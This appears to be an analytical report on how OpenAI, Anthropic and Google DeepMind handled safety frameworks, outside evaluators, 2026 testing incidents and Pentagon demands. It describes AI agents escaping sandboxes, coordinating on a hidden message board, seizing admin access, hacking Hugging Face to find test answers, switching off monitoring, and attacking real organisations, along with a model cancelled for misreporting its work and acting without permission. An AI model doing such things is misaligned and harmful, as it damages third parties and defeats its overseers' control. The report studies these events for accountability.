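Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this would be a Critical capability. Staff would report their results to the Safety Advisory Group, which would recommend a response. Altman or someone he designates would decide, and the SSC could still order a halt. OpenAI's rule for this case is the strictest any of the three has adopted, because it requires the company to stop developing the model until it has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level. If the model had only High capability, OpenAI could finish training it but would need adequate safeguards before releasing it.

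At Google DeepMind, staff would ask whether the model gave attackers enough help to cause severe additional harm. If it did, they would have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable, and get it accepted inside Google before general release. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists trusted access among Google's safeguards, so Google might also choose a narrower release. Google's engineers might already be using the model, because the company's rules on internal deployment focus on AI that could automate research.

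At Anthropic, the model would not cross a threshold just by being good at hacking, because none of the four thresholds covers hacking. But a model this skilled could perhaps sabotage Anthropic's own systems. That ability would bring it under the threshold for misaligned AI, and Anthropic would then have to assess the danger in a Risk Report. Executives could also choose to keep the model from the public for reasons outside the policy, whereas OpenAI and Google have a written rule that requires somebody to act.

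Ranking the companies on this example alone would be unfair, because all three have thresholds for a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.

### The update that OpenAI promised

OpenAI's strict rule was incomplete when the company first had to use it, because the framework doesn't specify which safeguards are good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but, as Not For Private Gain points out, its Astra model reached it before they were added. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, that it could not rule out a Critical ability to hack. The rule requires OpenAI to stop only until it has specified safeguards, so the company could end the stop by writing them itself.

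On August 18 OpenAI said it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. An overhead that large is good evidence that OpenAI was changing its practices as well as the framework.

The new version doesn't appear to have come out by early December. The April 2025 text, in which OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, predates the company's reorganisation and doesn't mention the powers the SSC gained from it. OpenAI has described newer safeguards in blog posts instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for models during research, in internal use and after release.

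These posts may contain much of what the new version would. But a company that writes its safeguards after seeing a model's results can fit them to the model it wants to release. A framework is meant to set the requirements earlier, before anyone knows which launch they will delay.

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while Google published one new version of its framework. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes quickly but makes each promise less dependable.

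### The weaker text that regulators can enforce

OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on May 28, 2026, to show how it would meet new rules in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer document, so the difference between the two matters.

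Not For Private Gain called the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. Its main comparisons were:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model with Critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No matching commitment |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
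| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | No matching responsibility |
| Internal deployment | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The criticism is largely right. If OpenAI kept training a model past the Critical level, it would break its own most important safety rule but might not break the one that California can enforce. OpenAI's lawyers presumably wanted to limit its legal risk, since a law that fines companies for breaking their promises encourages them to promise only what they are sure they can do. But outsiders should rely less on the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI chose to leave its strictest commitments out of the enforceable text.

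OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk levels for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the older framework in 2025.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic made the clearest promise to pause and has since withdrawn it. In its first policy, in September 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic says its earlier commitments didn't depend on what other developers did, although a footnote added in October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

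In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic's standard for the whole industry is much more demanding than its plan for itself. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even a team backed by a leading state would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing the model. The developer should also have controls that its own chief executive couldn't easily get around. Anthropic's plan for itself is to run ambitious security projects, keep records of all critical AI development,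 use AI to search them for problems, test its models and safeguards, and publish the results for outside review. It could do all of this and still be unable to show that the model was safe enough by the standard it recommends for the industry.

Anthropic still aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

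This goes further than Anthropic's prospectus, which Mowshowitz had read as ruling out a slowdown unless rivals joined in. But a pause in general release doesn't necessarily stop training or internal use, and Anthropic can end it at its own discretion. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, includes both voluntary steps and proposed principles for legislation. Anthropic also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes (2026).

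By default, OpenAI's promise to stop at the Critical level doesn't depend on what rivals do. In 2025, however, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributed this addition to competitive pressure. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI would have to conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can go, but a careless developer could still lead it to lower its standards.

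In its first framework, in May 2024, Google said it would pause further development or deployment, or add other precautions, if a model reached a testing threshold before protections were ready. In February 2025 Google replaced this with a response plan, and wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The main changes in version 3.1 do not appear to restore the earlier promise.

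Conditional promises are weak because, if each company waits for the others to stop, all of them can continue indefinitely while truthfully saying they are willing to stop. To stop together, they would need a way to check what was happening inside each other's companies. No developer would let a competitor do this, but it might let a neutral evaluator.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing shortly before release, through the same kind of connection customers use. They could learn what a model could do, but much less about how its developer trained, monitored and used it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access similar to an employee's.

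In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment, and Altman promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Both companies then had to decide what outsiders could see and publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

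In mid-November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

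| Arrangement | Access | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with internal tools and workspace | Anthropic can remove non-public information | METR publishes its conclusions and can disclose redactions that affected them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and pre-approved staff | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish it independently |
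| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a few models, selected tests and records | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information | One report on released models only; the SSC receives the full findings |
| METR's pilot with Google and three other developers | Google's most capable internal models during a four-week assessment | No important redactions beyond those METR noted | METR published a joint report |

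Anthropic appears to give evaluators the deepest access, but it can still withhold much of what they find. In its first report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is a legitimate reason, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up AI research might help rivals speed up their own.

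METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they still can't check its reasoning. This matters especially because METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce is taking no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research similarly stresses its right to explain the limits of its work in public.

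Evaluators' access to employees is a particular problem. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule might reasonably deter an employee with a complaint about a manager from calling. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

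Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concluded that the programme was a welcome step but fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which would leave OpenAI with three outside assessors and a specialist contractor. He cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

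GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear way to escalate problems. Programmes that last six weeks or four months are not continuous, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Google doesn't appear to have announced an embedded evaluator of its own. It uses outside testers for particular dangers, and its Gemini 4 Argon report has sections on independent tests for weapons, hacking and manipulation. It also took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem. The pilot was a serious outside check, but it was temporary, whereas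 a team that stays can notice changes from month to month.

Developers won't hand over their models to evaluators, but if an evaluator hands over its test questions instead, the developer could train a model on them and make the results worthless. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test inside a cryptographically secure environment that is meant to protect both sides. Google has also tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with both the questions and the model's internal settings hidden, according to *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026). The method could make test scores more trustworthy, but it can't show whether Google's staff ignored a warning or gave an AI agent too much access.

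None of these evaluators can stop a release, so they have to persuade someone who can. OpenAI has the most direct route, because Transluce can take its concerns straight to the SSC. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, but it would have to act on their findings through the directors it elects.

Transluce's access to the SSC is especially important because OpenAI won't let it publish results about models the company uses only internally. If Transluce finds something alarming in one of these models, the public will have to rely on the committee to act.

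## What has each company done when safety and release conflicted?

The most serious known incidents of 2026 began in tests of what models can do. To measure how well a model can hack, OpenAI and Anthropic switch off some of the safeguards that protect their public products and rely on the test environment to contain the model. The containment failed at both companies, and models attacked real organisations.

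### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. Many of the agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computers, and were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. By late May some had got onto the internet and were leaving messages for other agents on an internal system. An OpenAI team noticed both the internet access and the messages at about that time, six weeks before the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

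A clearer warning came on June 27, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the improvised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked the internal system offline, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut the system down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

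Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between July 10 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. They gained nothing, because most already had an answer that OpenAI's grading program would have accepted.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. But the staff who responded on June 27 had already found it, so the people who restarted the tests lacked information their colleagues had. The timeline in OpenAI's shorter public account leaves out the June 27 alert. OpenAI also had software that reads models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before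 the agents breached Hugging Face.

Staff more likely restarted because they saw the episode as an ordinary security problem, which ends once someone has fixed the vulnerability, and didn't ask why the agents kept looking for vulnerabilities. Commercial pressure doesn't explain the restart very well, because waiting would have delayed test results mainly for a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

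Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, but didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and by the next day its staff had connected the two events and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public quickly, on July 21, but in its first statement OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and didn't mention the warnings in May and June or the loss of control in early July, which it disclosed on August 26.

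On July 28 OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. This was accurate but didn't cover an incident on July 19, when a different research model regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems using material that earlier agents had left behind. That model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next flagship. OpenAI had trained it differently from Astra in the later stages and didn't plan to release it, but the connection was relevant to judging whether Astra was ready.

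Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and noted that OpenAI had set the investigation's scope as July 7 to July 13. That period excludes all the earlier warnings and the July 19 attack on OpenAI. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides little evidence about the decisions that let them continue.

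After the incident, OpenAI withdrew the main model involved, paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also introduced a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have stopped the test if the June 27 alert had counted as severe.

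### One Astra delayed, another cancelled

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra on August 7 because it couldn't rule out that the model had a Critical ability to hack. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had just argued that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, so the two companies had reversed their usual roles.

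OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in early September, less than four weeks after the announcement, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Only trusted testers could use the model's strongest hacking abilities. The delay led to extra tests and to a new requirement that models like Astra pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's own staff can use them, which closes part of the gap between internal and external deployment.

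On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

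This is the strongest public example of one of the three companies giving up a finished model for safety. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It hasn't said publicly whether Jain's team, Altman or the SSC made the decision. The two delays that Kolter described under oath in May came earlier, so they don't show who made this one.

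After cancelling a planned flagship model, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new flagship, and OpenAI lost some of what it had spent on the cancelled model. That month, the company said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta named as defendants both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee the business.

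Bonta's most damaging allegation is that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI may have published the serious cases and left out trivial ones, which would be defensible if it had explained where it drew the line. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the other 50 or so were trivial.

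OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had added. OpenAI is partly right, because Anthropic's models had also attacked real systems. But the warnings in May and June were specific to OpenAI, and they are the best evidence that it could have foreseen the attack.

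The state is asking a court to order changes, take any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is negligible for OpenAI, though the court could count violations differently. An order that let a judge supervise OpenAI's testing would matter far more.

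Bonta also cites problems that OpenAI itself reported, including its October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring. Other developers might conclude that publishing less is safer. But the allegation about the 80 incidents makes silence risky too, at least for a company that expects investigators to ask.

### Anthropic's restricted model and its own break-ins

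In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because it was unusually good at hacking. It gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software, and began testing safeguards on less capable models first, according to VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* (2026).

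Within weeks, outsiders reportedly gained access to the restricted model through a supplier's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no evidence that the outsiders had affected its core systems. A limited release protects the public only if every partner and supplier guards its access, and Anthropic only partly controls whether they do.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had delayed general access to this level of ability for about two months. It used the time to give defenders a head start and to build protections.

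Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On July 23 it began to review 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It contacted the affected organisations on July 27 and published an account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), on July 30. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by then had noticed the intrusion.

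In tests built by the company Irregular, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real business and carried on, while a research model stopped once it realised its target was real.

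Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but later withdrew that judgement. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe.

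Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that made it look worse. But the correction also shows that a quick first account is not very reliable, even from a developer trying to be open. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in test runs that its first search had missed. Britain's AI Security Institute separately reported an incident in its own testing of Mythos 5.

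After these failures, besides stopping its hacking tests, Anthropic temporarily halted some training, according to a summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). It also agreed to a much broader investigation by METR than the one at OpenAI. METR has at least eight weeks, can examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and can speak to employees who have permission to share confidential information.

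### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR concluded in November that this report had understated the acceleration. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

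On November 10, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. As the policy allows, it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

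The finding didn't stop a release, because Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 the day before and its policy requires security plans and reports at this threshold, not a halt. On November 30 Amodei announced a pause in general releases, 20 days after the finding and 11 days after the company sold its shares. The policy didn't require the pause, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a decision from investors, but an earlier announcement would have been a harder test of its priorities.

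Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as depending on AI that improves AI, so an announcement that this was happening faster than expected was both a warning and a sales pitch to investors.

### Google DeepMind's late paperwork and missed dates

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and opened it to free users within days. It published the first model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks after the release, and critics found it lacking in detail. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking promises about safety reporting that it made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul.

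Google said the early release was experimental and that full documentation would follow when the model became generally available. That distinction makes sense for a small trial but much less sense for a model that anyone can use, because people can still get dangerous help from an experimental model. Because the model card came late, outsiders couldn't check Google's tests during the weeks when the information would have been most useful, though the delay doesn't show that Google skipped any.

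Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late by August 2026, and no public account attributes the delay to safety. An undisclosed safety problem may have contributed, but Google would have had good reason to mention it, since caution is a more flattering explanation than the low morale that company sources described.

Google then began releasing models faster. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Three weeks earlier, Google had opened the more capable Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. This could have been a safety measure, since Google lists trusted access among its safeguards, or a way to ration scarce computing power. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is clearly better than its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, releasing a model about every two weeks leaves its Launch Review forum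 little time to work through doubts about each one, unless the models are similar enough to share most of their tests.

### Do fewer disclosed incidents mean fewer incidents?

Google DeepMind has the best record of the three companies if judged only by disclosed break-ins. Axios wrote in August that every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, but its examples came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google doesn't appear to have published a comparable account.

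Anthropic's experience shows why the count is unreliable. On July 22 it knew of no such incidents, although at least three had already happened. It found them by looking for them, and its first search turned up only six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A company with the same failure rate that checked only 5,000 runs would have about an 80% chance of finding none. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious.

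Google may actually have had fewer incidents. It has defended large computer systems for decades, and it may run fewer tests of this kind or isolate them better. To support this explanation, Google would need to publish how many test records it searched, what period they covered, and what it counted as an incident. The same information about OpenAI's 27 cases and Anthropic's four would make those counts comparable.

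Even complete counts would not explain the causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, which is longer than the gap between some releases.

### Did holding back also pay?

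| Model | What the company did | Length of delay | Did it give safety as the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited it to selected organisations | About two months until a similar model went on general sale | Yes: hacking |
| GPT-6 Astra | Slowed the release, then began with selected organisations | Up to four weeks | Yes: hacking |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled it | About a month until its replacement | Yes: deception and acting without permission |
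| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Missed a June target | Months | No |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Began with selected users | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's next advanced models | Paused general release | Since November 30 | Yes: safety and security measures need to catch up |

Each of these restraints also made some commercial sense, most clearly in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses don't want to pay for an AI agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI would have had reason to withdraw the model even if it cared only about customers. It was also facing an investigation that Bonta's office had announced that month.

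Limiting the release of Mythos Preview brought Anthropic enormous publicity. Tom's Hardware (2026) suggested that Anthropic's marketing might be "deliberately fearmongering for attention", but accepted that the model had helped Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fix hundreds of flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but less clear evidence that it was better at finding them. Those findings support some caution about the model as well as some skepticism about Anthropic's marketing.

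The delay of GPT-6 Astra may have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

A delay protects the public equally whether or not the company also had a commercial motive, but the motive affects how far anyone should rely on the company next time. Commercial interest and safety both favor delay when a model's faults annoy paying customers. They conflict when customers would like the model but the harm would fall on other people, as with hacking. The Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra decisions are therefore better evidence of restraint than the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, although the cancellation was more dramatic. However, the Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra delays were short, and neither company faced a long period of losing customers to a rival.

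## How did each company respond to military demands?

The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made much the same demand of all three companies. It wanted to use their models for any lawful purpose, without extra limits set by the developer. Anthropic refused in February 2026, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal business. OpenAI announced an agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and Google signed its own two months later.

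### Earlier promises

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. After employees protested and several resigned, Google decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026). It then published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. Google withdrew that promise in February 2025, and Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, argued that democracies should lead in AI. In 2014, by contrast, DeepMind's founders had reportedly made Google promise not to use their technology for military purposes.

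OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024. It then deleted the phrase so that it could work with the Pentagon on projects such as cybersecurity, but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people.

Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in classified work. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let officials use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits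 or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can buy location records and other commercial data, and a model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, an objection to current technology rather than to autonomous weapons in general.

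On February 24, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's demands. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

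The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google from selling Anthropic computing power. The formal designation Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower and excluded it from supplying national security systems. That same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their latest draft contract.

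### The government's case

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to either limit. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

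The complaint about permission is reasonable, because commanders don't want to have to call a supplier during an attack, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it doesn't justify telling contractors to drop Anthropic in work unrelated to the military.

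The government needed stronger evidence for its fear that Anthropic would sabotage its models. Anthropic showed that it can't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government backed away from the claim that it could. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral views into a model before delivering it. This is technically possible for any developer, and the Pentagon's tests might miss it, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models. The remaining basis for the fear was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of what it had said to the press.

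### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A law on buying national security systems, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures (March 26) | Refused to suspend the designation (April 8) |
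| Main ruling | Measures unlawful (August 27) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (September 25) |
| Appeals | The government appealed against the March ruling; both sides agreed to wait for the Washington court | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (October 13); undecided in mid-November |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given it a chance to respond first. She relied heavily on the fact that officials kept negotiating after the designation and by April were discussing how the government could use Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted hacking model. Lin wrote that none of this was "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". Her judgment also covered eight other agencies that had stopped using Anthropic's products, but left the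 Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means, MeriTalk reported.

A week later Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was probably relying on the second designation, which Lin's judgment didn't remove.

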